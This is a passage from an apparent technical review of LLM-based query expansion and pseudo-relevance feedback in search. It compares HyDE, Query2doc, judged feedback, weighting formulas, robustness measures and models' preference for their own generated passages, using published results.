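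Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, counted the added terms that had no support in any document judged relevant to the query. Query2doc added 27.8 such terms per query and HyDE added 57.5. Their own method, which prefers terms that also occur in the top search results, added 4.3. Yet average nDCG@10 across four collections was 41.1 for Query2doc, 39.9 for HyDE and 40.3 for their method.

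This is weaker evidence that unsupported terms are harmless than it appears. A term can be correct and still count as unsupported if the judged documents don't use it. The filtered method also adds far fewer terms of every kind, about 10 per query compared with 43 and 87, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unsupported ones. Plain search scored about 41.0 on these collections, so none of the methods had a large gain over it that unsupported terms could reduce.

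The same two groups report opposite results for SPLADE. On a collection of Covid-19 research, SPLADE without expansion scores about 73 in both papers. Query2doc lowers this to 63.9 for Jaiswal and colleagues and raises it to 79.2 for Barron and colleagues. One difference is that Jaiswal and colleagues generated the passages with a 9-billion-parameter model, while Barron and colleagues used one with about 120 billion. The choice of model also mattered in the original HyDE experiments when the retriever was good. A version of Contriever trained on labelled searches scored 62.1 by itself, 60.2 with passages from an 11-billion-parameter model and 67.4 with passages from GPT-3. The other difference is that Barron and colleagues encoded the query and the passage separately and gave the query half of the total weight. Nobody has varied the two factors together on this collection, so it is unclear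 how much each contributes.

### Retrieved documents compared with written passages

Papers introducing a new method often change both the source of the feedback text and the formula for using it. Jedidi's 2026 study separates the two. It covers 13 collections from BEIR, a set of public search tests, and uses one language model, Qwen3-14B. The feedback set contains at most eight documents or passages. For HyDE, the model writes eight passages of up to 512 tokens each.

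Retrieved documents got a fairer test than in ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback because the same model first judged their relevance. It graded each of the top ten from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and the system kept all the documents that shared the highest grade. This approach builds on *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024), which had a model pick out relevant documents instead of inventing them. If every document gets a 0, however, they all share the highest grade, and the system keeps the top eight, as ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback would.

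The study also tried two combinations. In one, the model read the top ten documents before writing its passages. In the other, the system took the judged documents and filled any remaining places, up to eight, with passages the model had written without reading anything. The table gives average nDCG@20 with Rocchio's formula.

| Feedback set | BM25 | Contriever | Contriever trained on labelled searches |
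|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Top eight documents, unjudged | 37.3 | 28.5 | 36.7 |
| Top documents that the model judged relevant | 43.0 | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| Passages written without reading | 44.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| Passages written after reading the top ten | 44.6 | 36.6 | 43.5 |
| Judged documents plus written passages | 45.2 | 39.5 | 44.6 |

With BM25, having the model judge the documents improves on ordinary feedback by 5.7 points. Having it write passages instead adds only another 1.5. Most of the improvement over ordinary feedback is therefore available without the model writing any passages, as long as it can reject bad documents. With both versions of Contriever, ordinary feedback lowers the score, but feedback from judged documents raises it.

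Even the 1.5 points may overstate the advantage of invented text. The model can always write eight passages, but when BM25 finds only one good document, the judged feedback set has only that one. Jedidi therefore ran a control that matched the number of written passages to the number of judged documents for each query. With BM25, the score for written passages fell from 44.5 to 43.8, only 0.8 above judged documents. With Contriever, both scored 35.6, and with the trained version the scores were 42.8 and 42.5. A large part of HyDE's advantage therefore comes from having more text.

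Judging more documents has a similar effect. When the model judged about 20 of BM25's results instead of ten, feedback from the judged documents worked as well as HyDE, and when it judged more than 40, the feedback worked better. The feedback set still contained at most eight documents, so the gain came from having more candidates to choose from.

A better first search also helps. The next table uses BM25 for every second search and varies only the source of the candidate documents.

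| First search | Judged documents | Passages written after reading | Judged documents plus written passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| HyDE with BM25 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| Contriever trained on labelled searches | 46.1 | 47.3 | 47.2 |

In the middle row, the model writes passages, BM25 finds real documents like them, the model judges those documents, and BM25 searches again. The real documents are better feedback than the generated passages used to find them (46.1 compared with 44.5), as one would expect if an invented passage is mainly a way to reach evidence the model doesn't have.

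Reading BM25's results barely improved the passages the model wrote, raising their score from 44.5 to 44.6. Reading the trained Contriever's results raised it to 47.3. HyDE is the better search of the two when each is used alone, at 44.5 to 40.4, but its results helped the model less. Jedidi suggests that documents found with the model's own passages resemble those passages and so add little new information. If so, a first search that works differently from the second may help more than one that scores higher.

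These methods slow down search. Wang and colleagues measured an ordinary BM25 search at 16 milliseconds. With Query2doc, the search took 177 milliseconds because the query had many more words, and the call to the language model took over two seconds. Faster models will have shortened that call since 2023, but users will notice a delay of even part of a second. Jedidi timed the language model's share of the work and found that methods using retrieved documents were generally slower than HyDE. They slowed down further as the number of candidates grew, so judging 40 documents improves accuracy but adds a considerable delay.

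Writing the feedback text in advance avoids the wait. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo Relevance Feedback is Enough to Close the Gap*, had a model prepare summaries, keywords and similar notes for each document before any query arrived. At search time, the notes for the top-ranked documents are added to the prompt of a language model that serves as a dense retriever. In one configuration, this raised a 3-billion-parameter retriever's score on the 2019 web questions from 37.0 to 50.1, close to the 50.6 of an 8-billion-parameter retriever without feedback. Because the notes cannot be tailored to the query, the method also depends on the first search finding suitable documents.

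### Choosing the feedback weight

The original HyDE formula gives the query the same weight as each generated passage. With eight passages, the query has 11 per cent of the total weight, whereas the Rocchio setting in Jedidi's study gives it 40 per cent. Changing only this weighting raises HyDE's average score with Contriever from 32.7 to 37.1. Feedback from unjudged documents scores below a search with no feedback under either weighting.

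The choice makes almost no difference for judged documents (35.5 compared with 35.6). One likely reason is that there are often fewer judged documents. A plain average gives the query half the weight when the feedback set has one document and a third when it has two, so the query's weight is already close to 40 per cent.

A poorly chosen weight can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which source is better. On Contriever, judged documents appear to beat written passages by 2.8 points with a plain average, but written passages lead by 1.5 points with the Rocchio weights.

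Jedidi and Lin (2025) had made a similar comparison for BM25 in *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE*. Because many systems simply joined the generated text to the query, they tested that practice against the older formulas on 14 collections. The figures below are average recall in the top 20 results, as percentages, using passages generated by Qwen3-14B. BM25 without expansion scored 28.8.

| Update | How the query counts | Recall@20 |
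|---|---|---|
| Eight passages joined to the query | Appears once | 30.2 |
| Plain average of selected terms | Same as one passage | 32.5 |
| Query2doc, with one passage | Appears five times | 33.0 |
| RM3 | Half of the total | 33.2 |
| MuGI, with eight passages | Repeated up to a fifth of the passages' length | 33.4 |
| Rocchio | A third more than the average passage | 34.7 |

The first two rows differ mainly in the choice of words. Discarding common words and weak terms before averaging adds 2.3 points. Rocchio's formula adds another 2.2 points over the plain average by giving the query more weight. The query's weight cannot be the whole explanation, because RM3 also weights the query heavily and scores 1.5 points lower than Rocchio.

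On the 13 BEIR collections, RM3 beats Rocchio's formula when the feedback consists of unjudged retrieved documents, but loses by 43.6 to 44.5 when it consists of passages written by a model. RM3 gives more weight to documents that fit the query well, which ought to help when some of them are off topic. A model's passages are all attempts to answer the same question, so weighting them differently may help less.

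Barron and colleagues varied the query's share from 10 to 90 per cent for their four kinds of text, making 114 settings. Every setting that gave the query at least 30 per cent beat the unexpanded search. The 11 settings that did not beat it all gave the query 10 or 20 per cent, and the plain HyDE average with eight passages falls in that range. But these results are averages for one retriever on three scientific collections, and a weight that works well on average can still be wrong for a particular query.

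The right weight also depends on what the user is looking for. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes a research assistant for astrophysics, compared HyDE with the plain query. When the user wanted one particular paper, HyDE did not find it more often and ranked it significantly lower, possibly because the invented text diluted the query's most distinctive words. When several papers were relevant, HyDE retrieved more of them as candidates. The system kept the plain query, and its developers proposed using HyDE only to gather candidates and the original query to rank them.

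### Did the model already know the answer?

Memorization could also explain these gains. Search tests often use Wikipedia and other public text that models have seen in training, so a supposedly hypothetical document may repeat the sentence that the search is meant to find. In that case, the scores would be a poor guide to performance on new or private material.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested this on three collections of factual claims, each with known evidence for or against the claim. Seven models wrote passages for Query2doc and HyDE. A claim counted as "matched" if GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, judged that any sentence in the passage written for it followed from the known evidence. Between 28 and 84 per cent of claims were matched, depending on the model, the method and the collection. Two of the researchers also checked 1,000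 passages by hand and found the same pattern.

Searches worked much better for matched claims than for unmatched ones. On FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia, Query2doc with GPT-4o-mini retrieved 40.5 per cent of the evidence for matched claims in the top five results, and 23.8 per cent for unmatched claims. BM25 without expansion retrieved 31 per cent. The paper concludes that expansion improves results consistently only when the model has reproduced some of the evidence.

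That conclusion depends on BM25's score for each group, which the comparison leaves out. The 31 per cent is BM25's average over all claims, and unmatched claims may be harder for any search. About 76 per cent of the claims were matched in this case. If BM25 alone scored 31 on both groups, expansion gained 9.5 points on matched claims and lost 7.2 on unmatched ones. But if BM25 scored 20 on unmatched claims, it must have scored about 34.5 on matched ones, and expansion gained 6.0 points on matched claims and 3.8 on unmatched ones. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

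HyDE's results on FEVER also fit the objection poorly. Contriever alone put 26.8 per cent of the evidence in the top five. HyDE exceeded this even on unmatched claims with four of the seven models, reaching 30.4 per cent with the largest Llama model. If unmatched claims are harder than average, the real gains on them were larger. Query2doc, however, fell below BM25's overall average on unmatched claims with all seven models.

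"Leakage" can also mean two things. A model may have memorised a test's documents, which would make its score misleading, or it may know that Bolshevik revolutionaries killed Nicholas II from the many texts that mention it. HyDE and Query2doc are meant to use the second kind of knowledge, which would also help a real user who asked about the tsar. Checking whether a passage contains the evidence cannot separate the two cases, and Yoon and colleagues explicitly do not claim a causal link.

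Later papers acknowledge the objection but do not settle it. Barron and colleagues mention that a model may reproduce evidence from a test, but their shuffling experiment cannot rule this out, because shuffling leaves a memorised name in the query. Jaiswal and colleagues filter memorised associations, keeping those that the collection supports. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found that gains were generally much smaller when the model lacked knowledge of the subject, a result that either kind of leakage would produce.

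A better test would use material that the model cannot have seen. *Never Come Up Empty* (2025) partly did this by using programming questions that users posted on Stack Overflow after the model's release. But the model may have seen answers to those questions in older material. The test also had a model grade the final replies, whose quality depends partly on what the answering model knew without searching. A stronger test would compare searches with and without expansion on the same queries, using newly written documents about invented facts.

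Until someone runs such a test on a wide range of collections, the BEIR averages are a doubtful guide to how well generated passages would work on a company's internal files. Judged documents are a safer choice there because their words come from the files themselves. In Jedidi's equal-number comparison with BM25, they scored less than a point lower than generated passages.

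## Recognising questions on which the first pass is too poor to use

Feedback can raise the average score while making half of all searches worse, and the people who ran those searches don't benefit from the improvement in the others. It therefore matters how many searches feedback harms, and whether a system can recognise them in advance.

### Counting the searches that feedback harms

The usual count is the robustness index, which Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, defines as

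robustness index = (queries helped − queries harmed) / all queries

The index is 1 if feedback helps every query, −1 if it harms every query, and 0 if it helps as many as it harms. When there are no ties, an index of 0.34 means that feedback helps 67 of every 100 queries and harms 33.

The same count can be applied to whole collections. In Jedidi's BM25 results, Rocchio's formula with unjudged documents raises the average score by 0.8 points. But scores rise on only six of the 13 collections, fall on six and stay the same on one, so the index is 0. The average rises because the gains total 24.4 points and the losses 13.7. For example, a collection for finding counter-arguments gains 5.9 points, while a biomedical one loses 4.1. RM3 has a higher index, 0.38, because it raises scores on nine collections and lowers them on four.

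Counting the other Rocchio results in the same way gives this table, with the index in brackets.

| Feedback set | BM25 | Contriever | Contriever trained on labelled searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eight documents, unjudged | 6 up, 6 down (0) | 4 up, 9 down (−0.38) | 1 up, 12 down (−0.85) |
| Documents that the model judged relevant | 13 up (1) | 13 up (1) | 9 up, 2 down (0.54) |
| Passages written without reading | 13 up (1) | 10 up, 3 down (0.54) | 10 up, 3 down (0.54) |

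With plain Contriever, written passages have the higher average, but they lower the score on three collections and judged documents lower it on none.

A collection that gains on average can still contain many queries that lose. Collins-Thompson counted the losing queries among 700 from six TREC test sets. The expansion method, which resembled RM3, took 20 words from the top 50 documents and gave the original query half the total weight. The last two columns of the table show a more cautious version, explained below.

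| Test set | Change in average precision | Robustness index | Change, cautious version | Index, cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1 and 2 | +31.9% | 0.48 | +33.2% | 0.59 |
| TREC 7 | +13.8% | 0.41 | +15.1% | 0.56 |
| TREC 8 | +15.5% | 0.43 | +14.5% | 0.43 |
| Robust 2004 | +13.5% | 0.34 | +13.9% | 0.38 |
| wt10g (web pages) | +5.2% | −0.03 | +14.0% | 0.27 |
| gov2 (government websites) | +6.5% | 0.09 | +9.8% | 0.26 |

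On the web pages, ordinary expansion raises average precision by 5 per cent even though it harms slightly more queries than it helps. The index is also limited, because it counts a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one. Collins-Thompson therefore also counted how many relevant documents the harmed queries lost from their top 20 results, which came to 59 on the web pages and 171 on the government sites.

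Feedback from retrieved documents and feedback from generated text tend to harm different queries. *Generative and Pseudo-Relevant Feedback for Sparse, Dense and Learned Sparse Retrieval* (Mackie, Chatterjee and Dalton, 2023) compared the two on 249 news topics, measuring recall in the top 1,000 results. RM3, which uses retrieved documents, helped 139 topics and harmed 47, while generated text helped 150 and harmed 53. The net proportion of topics helped was therefore similar, at 0.37 for RM3 and 0.39 for generated text. But generated text did not harm 33 of the 47 topics that RM3 harmed. Both methods harmed the remaining 14 or so, compared with about 10 expected if their failures were unrelated.

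For a question about objections to "clear-cutting", the first search found general articles about forestry. RM3 added "timber", "logging" and "industry" to the query, and recall fell from 33 to 29 per cent. The language model connected clear-cutting with habitat and deforestation without a search. For "human stampede", the retrieved articles supplied "Saudi" and "China", the places where the events in the relevant documents had happened. The model wrote about stampedes in India that those documents do not mention.

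Mackie and colleagues used this by running both expanded searches and merging the two rankings:

score(d) = λ / (60 + rank in the first list) + (1 − λ) / (60 + rank in the second list)

Merging the two searches' results keeps a document near the top if either search ranks it highly. Merging significantly improved recall over ordinary feedback in 17 of 18 experiments, without anyone having to predict which method would fail. However, it requires an extra search for every query.

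### Predicting which queries to leave alone

A less demanding remedy is to predict when the first search has gone badly and skip feedback for those queries. Amati, Carpineto and Romano explored this idea early on in *Query Difficulty, Robustness, and Selective Application of Query Expansion* (2004). The prediction is difficult because the system has no relevance judgements at this point and has to rely on the query and the results alone.

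The best-known predictor is the clarity score, which Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft introduced in 2002. It compares the words of the top results with those of the whole collection:

clarity = Σ P(w|R) · log₂( P(w|R) / P(w|C) )

P(w|R) is the relevance model from the first search, and P(w|C) is the share of the collection's words that are w. When the top results concentrate on one subject, their common words are much rarer in the collection, and the score is high. When the results mix many subjects, their word frequencies resemble the collection's, and the score is close to zero.

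Take the copper query, and suppose that the collection uses "copper", "mine", "Chile" and "ore" equally often. If the feedback documents are weighted equally, the two about copper mining, (2, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 2), have a clarity of 0.52. Replacing the first with the Chilean document (1, 2, 4, 0) lowers clarity to 0.06, which is a good reason to skip feedback. But the two Chilean documents together score 0.53, slightly more than the two good ones. Clarity can therefore reveal scattered results, but it misses results that agree on the wrong subject, which is the error that averaging cannot remove.

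Later predictors use other signals, such as the spread of the top documents' scores, or a trained language model, as in *Groupwise Query Performance Prediction with BERT* (2022). They still mostly predict how good the first results are, which is only a rough guide to how much feedback will change them for better or worse. Feedback can do little harm if the first search found nothing relevant, and it can add little if the search found nearly everything.

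A query's difficulty may be more useful for choosing the source of feedback than for deciding whether to use it. Mackie and colleagues found that, on the news topics, RM3 had higher average precision than generated text for the easiest quarter of queries, while generated text was better for the rest.

Some evidence suggests that poor first results make feedback fail. In *Pseudo Relevance Feedback with Deep Language Models and Dense Retrievers*, Li, Mourad and colleagues (2021) added top-ranked passages to the query given to a neural reranker, a model that reorders the results of an earlier search. This significantly improved results on TREC's 2019 web questions and had mixed effects on three other sets. It produced no significant gain on a set of questions chosen because search systems do badly on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the first results, which is plausible, although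 the sets also differ in other ways.

Collins-Thompson's cautious version replaces the yes-or-no decision with a calculation for each query. Ordinary expansion first proposes up to 100 words and estimates how useful each will be. An optimiser then chooses the weights x that maximise

p·x − (κ/2)·xᵀΣx

where p holds the estimated values of the words. The second term is a penalty for risk. The matrix Σ describes the uncertainty about the words and the relations between them, and κ sets how strongly the system avoids risk. The idea comes from finance, where an investor gives up some expected return to avoid holding many shares that could all fall together. Here the user's own query plays the part of the safe asset. The optimiser must give the user's words nearly full weight, and it may not choose new words that all relate to one part of the query. For "copper mine", a list of words about mines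 in general would fail that test. If no new word is worth the risk, the query stays as it was.

As the table shows, the index rose on five of the six test sets and stayed the same on the sixth, with almost no loss of average precision. Losses of more than 60 per cent of a query's average precision nearly disappeared. The index rose most on the web pages and government sites, which are the fairer tests because some of the tuning used queries from the TREC 1 and 2 and TREC 7 and 8 sets. The method also limited the damage from a deliberately bad expansion formula that favoured rare words. On the web pages, that formula lowered average precision by 35 per cent on its own and by 6 per cent with the optimiser.

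### Cleaning the feedback set

Skipping feedback gives up any useful material the first search found. Albishre (2026) points out in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* that a recent selective method still uses the ordinary top documents whenever it applies feedback. The alternative is to keep feedback but choose the documents more carefully.

In 1998, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley reordered the first results before taking the feedback set from the top. They first used hand-written conditions, such as requiring certain words to appear close together, then an automatic method that estimated which query words tend to occur together. A document that matches two unrelated query words is better evidence of relevance than one that matches two words for nearly the same thing. They found that reordering often prevented query drift, and that the automatic method was competitive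 with the best manual one.

Albishre examined BM25's top 100 passages for each of 97 web questions from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tracks. Only 21 per cent of the relevant passages in these lists were in the top ten. Albishre concludes that rank is a poor guide to which documents make good feedback.

The headline figure exaggerates the problem. If rank were unrelated to relevance, 90 per cent of the relevant passages would lie outside the top ten, because 90 per cent of all the passages do. Dividing the published counts by the number of passages at each depth shows that 57 per cent of passages in the top ten are relevant, compared with 43 per cent at ranks 11 to 20, 29 per cent at ranks 21 to 50 and 17 per cent at ranks 51 to 100. Rank is an imperfect guide, but a passage in the top ten is more than three times as likely to be relevant as one in the bottom half. The study also reports a weak correlation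 of 0.20 between BM25 scores and relevance. This correlation pools all the questions, and BM25 scores for different questions are not on a common scale, so it probably understates how well the scores sort the results of a single search.

The ranking failed on the 12 hardest questions, where 89 per cent of the relevant passages were outside the top ten, almost exactly what a random order would produce. Twelve questions are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, the top-ranked passages are no better for feedback than passages picked at random from the list on the questions where the user most needs help.

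To find out how good the feedback set could be, Albishre then used the official judgements to choose the ten best of the 100 passages. The share of relevant passages rose from 57 to 90 per cent. The suggestions for approaching this without judgements are less convincing. One is to count how many of the query's words a passage contains, because a difference in vocabulary caused 59 of 61 extreme cases of relevant passages being ranked badly. But Albishre had selected those 61 cases because they shared few words with the query, and all of them were already known to be relevant. Irrelevant passages often share few words with the query too.

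Albishre also did not measure whether a cleaner feedback set improves the search. Otero and Parapar (2026) did, in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*. A language model classified each of the top documents as relevant or not, and the system then applied RM3 only to the accepted documents. They tried Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, and MonoT5, a model trained to judge relevance. For comparison, they ran RM3 on only those top documents that TREC's assessors had judged relevant. The table gives average precision on a 100-point scale.

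| Collection | No feedback | RM3 | Llama filter | Llama filter with instructions | MonoT5 filter | Assessors' judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press news | 22.1 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 29.8 | 38.5 |
| Robust 2004 news | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 27.5 |
| WT10G web pages | 15.2 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 21.2 | 20.4 | 28.3 |
| 2020 web questions | 32.9 | 33.7 | 37.2 | – | 39.4 | 43.5 |

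Both filters beat plain RM3 on all four collections, although Llama's gain was statistically significant on only two. On the first three, Llama closed only 9 to 18 per cent of the gap between RM3 and the assessors' judgements.

The "with instructions" column explains much of the shortfall. A TREC topic has a short title, which serves as the query, and a paragraph telling assessors what to count as relevant. When Llama was also given that paragraph, it recovered between 42 and 52 per cent of the distance. Otero and Parapar also report a severe drop in the number of harmed queries, but give no figures. The same small model judged relevance much better with a description of what the user wanted, which even a larger model could not get from a two-word query.

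### When the model does not know the answer

To write a hypothetical document, a model has to produce relevant text rather than just recognise it, as it does when filtering, and the result may depend on whether it knows the subject. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues tested this in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They first had a model answer each question and compared its reply with the reference answer, requiring an exact match for short factual answers and using GPT-4 Turbo to judge longer ones. They used the results to divide the questions into those the model knew and those it did not. They then searched with each original question and with several expanded versions of it.

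The next table shows the change in nDCG@10 with BM25 when Llama 3 8B writes a passage for the query.

| Question set | Score without expansion: unknown / known | Change when unknown | Change when known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 27.2 / 20.1 | −1.13 | +4.00 |
| Natural Questions | 21.7 / 19.9 | +7.42 | +9.44 |
| TriviaQA | 22.1 / 22.5 | +3.18 | +3.93 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 57.4 / 39.7 | +1.55 | +1.09 |

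On the web searches, adding a passage the model wrote about something it doesn't know makes the results worse. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, with a change of −0.55 when it lacked the knowledge and +5.20 when it had it. On the other three sets, expansion helps even when the model gave the wrong answer, and on the biomedical questions it helps slightly more than when the answer was right, so these sets do not support a general rule that ignorance leads to harm.

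Part of the difference on MS MARCO may come from BM25's starting scores rather than the model's knowledge. BM25 already scored seven points higher on the questions the model did not know, so expansion had less room to improve those results and more room to harm them. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the two groups start within two points of each other, the advantage of knowing the answer is smaller, at 2.0 and 0.8 points.

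The type of question also matters. When the model lacked the answer, its passages failed to improve web searches beginning with "what" or "who", but still improved "how" searches. Abe and colleagues suggest that an answer to "who" usually contains a name, which harms the search if it is wrong, while instructions can contain a mistake and still use mostly the right vocabulary. Rewriting the question without answering it was safer. On MS MARCO, this raised the score by only 0.01 on questions where the model lacked the answer, and by 1.79 where it had the answer.

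Ambiguous queries fail in a different way, because the model may know a lot about the wrong meaning. Abe and colleagues used topics from TREC's Web Track and counted queries with at least four subtopics as highly ambiguous. Keywords written by the model lowered recall in the top 100 results by 17.4 points on these queries and 4.6 points on the others, but raised nDCG@10 by 11.3 and 5.1 points respectively. The first ten results improved while the list as a whole lost much of its variety, which can't be seen from nDCG@10 alone.

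In a further test, the researchers took names shared by several people or things and ranked the meanings by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. Expansion generally helped, or at least did no harm, when the user wanted one of the most popular meanings, but the benefit shrank for rarer ones. A user looking for the less famous of two people with the same name may therefore do better with the plain query.

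These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models contain more factual knowledge, which should move many questions from the unknown group to the known one, but that knowledge will not be enough to determine which of two namesakes the user means.

### Good search engines have more to lose

Feedback can also fail because the first pass was already good. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 retrieval models with expansions generated by GPT-3.5. The better a model was without expansion, the less it gained, and the best ones generally got worse. The figures below are changes in nDCG@10 from adding a HyDE passage, with the original score in brackets.

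| Retrieval model | 2019 web questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, an early dense retriever | +18.8 (38.4) | +3.6 (14.4) |
| Contriever trained on labelled searches | +9.3 (62.3) | −0.3 (29.6) |
| MonoT5-3B, a large reranker | −4.0 (71.7) | −14.7 (45.9) |

Weller and colleagues propose that a generated passage helps a weak model find documents on the right subject but obscures the finer differences that a strong model uses to rank them. The pattern is also expected because most of a strong model's rankings are already good, so many more of them could get worse than could improve. The same applies to a language model that revises answers when most of them are already right.

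There were exceptions. When the query was a long argument and the task was to find a counter-argument, adding a HyDE passage raised MonoT5-3B's score by 15.8 points and lowered DPR's by 4.5. The paper recommends expansion for very long queries based on results like this. But in another set of long queries, where people describe a book or film whose title they have forgotten, adding a HyDE passage lowered MonoT5-3B's score by 26.8 points.

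The experiment also had limits that probably counted against expansion. In most of the tests, the models only reordered BM25's top 100 documents, so expansion could not bring in a relevant document that BM25 had missed, though the trend held in a check with up to 10,000 documents. The models also read the query and the generated text together, without a separate feedback weight.

That second limit may matter more. In *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, Sun (2026) kept the generated text fixed and changed only how a dense retriever used it. Much of the harm came from how the text was combined with the query. Encoding the query and the expansion separately, then taking a weighted average, improved results by up to 12.9 per cent over joining the texts or searching with the expansion alone. Barron and colleagues also obtained gains with a strong retriever when they encoded the two separately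 and gave the query enough weight.

Expansion can still worsen newer retrievers' results when the added text is poorly suited to them. On the 2019 web questions, *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion* (2026) reports that an untrained model's expansions lowered nDCG@10 from 70.2 to 66.8 with BGE, a strong dense retriever. Training the writing model on which expansions had improved searches turned the loss into a gain. Strong retrievers therefore seem able to benefit from expansion, though careless expansion seems to hurt them more than it hurts weaker ones.

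### How good a confidence check has to be

The results of Abe and colleagues suggest expanding the query only when the model can answer the question correctly. Their experiment used reference answers to identify those questions. A working system has no reference answers, so it would have to rely on the model's own assessment of whether it can answer, even on questions where it lacks the knowledge. Abe and colleagues leave such a check to future work.

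Their figures do show how accurate the check would have to be. Let s be the share of questions the model knows, G the average gain from expansion on those, and L the average loss on the rest. Suppose the check is wrong on a proportion e of each group. Expanding every query changes the average score by sG − (1 − s)L, and expanding only when the check approves changes it by sG(1 − e) − (1 − s)Le. The check is worth having if

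e < (1 − s)L / (sG + (1 − s)L)

With the MS MARCO figures, G is 4.00 and L is 1.13. If the model knows half of the questions, expanding every query gains 1.4 points, and a perfect check would raise that to 2.0. The check must be right at least 78 per cent of the time to do better than no check. When a model knows more, a check can add less and must be more accurate to help. If the model knows 80 per cent of the questions, the check must be right at least 93 per cent of the time, and even a perfect one adds only 0.2 points.

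The calculation optimistically assumes that the check's mistakes fall at random within each group. The check fails on questions where the model is confident and wrong, and those are probably also the questions where the passage repeats a wrong name most often. The losses that the check misses could therefore be larger than average.

In a small test of whether a model's confidence is useful, Otero and Parapar weighted each accepted document by the probability that the model gave to the answer "true". This improved average precision on three of the four collections with MonoT5, but lowered it slightly on three with Llama. So the confidence of MonoT5, which was trained to judge relevance, provided some extra information, while that of Llama, a general-purpose model, added little beyond its yes or no.

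Judging a retrieved document is less circular for a model than judging its own knowledge, because it can read the evidence in the document. A model that cannot name the director of an obscure film can still recognise that a document names the director. It cannot tell whether the document is right, but a search engine only has to find the document, not check its accuracy.

Some recent systems apply the same principle to generated text by checking it against the collection. Sun's method gives an expansion a high weight only if it retrieves documents strongly and those documents agree with what the original query found. It sets the weight from a small, unlabelled sample of incoming queries, and did up to 3.8 per cent better than a fixed weight tuned on separate data. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) similarly uses vocabulary overlap to characterise when rewriting helps or hurts a dense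 retriever. Neither check depends on the model's self-assessment. But agreement with the first search is reassuring only if that search was on the right subject. When it returned two documents about Chile, a passage about Chilean travel would agree with them very well.

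## Having the model write its own background text and examples

A hypothetical document only has to lead a search engine to real documents, so many of its mistakes do no harm. The risk is greater when a model answers directly from text it wrote itself, because there is no real document to correct the mistakes. Several methods still have a model write such text before answering, in the hope of improving the answer.

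### Writing a background passage

In GenRead, a method from 2022, the model answers a factual question in two steps. It first writes a background document for the question, then receives the question and document together and answers from the document. In a closely related method called recitation, the model tries to write out a relevant passage it remembers from its training text, and then answers. Neither method includes a step for checking the generated text.

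A background passage that the model writes itself adds no new evidence, but it can help the model use what it already knows. For example, a model that has written down the name of a film's director can use it to recall the director's birth year. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering without being told to, so they probably get some of this benefit anyway.

Some systems give the model both its own passage and a retrieved one, so that the answer can draw on both the model's training and the search results. This can also make answers worse. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes answered a question correctly from a retrieved passage alone, but failed once their own passage was added.

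### When the model's passage contradicts a retrieved one

To find out why, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, had four models answer factual questions twice, once from a passage they had written and once from the top Wikipedia passage that Contriever found. They kept the questions for which exactly one of the two answers was right and each answer appeared word for word in its passage. Each model then answered these questions using both passages together, in random order and at about the same length. The table gives the percentage of right answers on two question sets.

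| Model | Natural Questions, own passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, own passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

Choosing between the two passages at random would score about 50 in every column. The models mostly gave the answer in their own passage, whether or not that answer was right.

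GPT-4's preference for its own passages was more reasonable than the low scores suggest. When the two passages disagreed on Natural Questions, GPT-4's own was right in 1,120 cases and the retrieved one in only 763. But GPT-4 could barely tell when its own passage was wrong. It answered about 61.5 per cent of these questions correctly, and always following its own passage would have given 59.5 per cent.

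To test whether a model simply favours the passage that agrees with the answer it would have given anyway, Tan and colleagues removed every question on which the model's unaided answer matched either passage. On the remaining Natural Questions cases in which the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage 68 per cent of the time and the retrieved one 13 per cent.

The wording of the passages explained more of the preference. A passage written to answer a question tends to repeat the question's words. On TriviaQA, the average word overlap with the question was 0.37 for the models' passages and 0.18 for the retrieved ones. The preference was generally stronger where this gap was wider. The retrieved passages were also fragments, because search indexes usually split articles into pieces of about 100 words. When the researchers let the models write longer passages and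 cut them off in the same way, the preference weakened. The ratio of answers from the model's own passage to answers from the retrieved one fell from about seven to about three for GPT-3.5, and from about four to 1.6 for Llama 2 13B. An engineer could therefore reduce the problem by retrieving whole sections of an article instead of pieces cut at arbitrary points.

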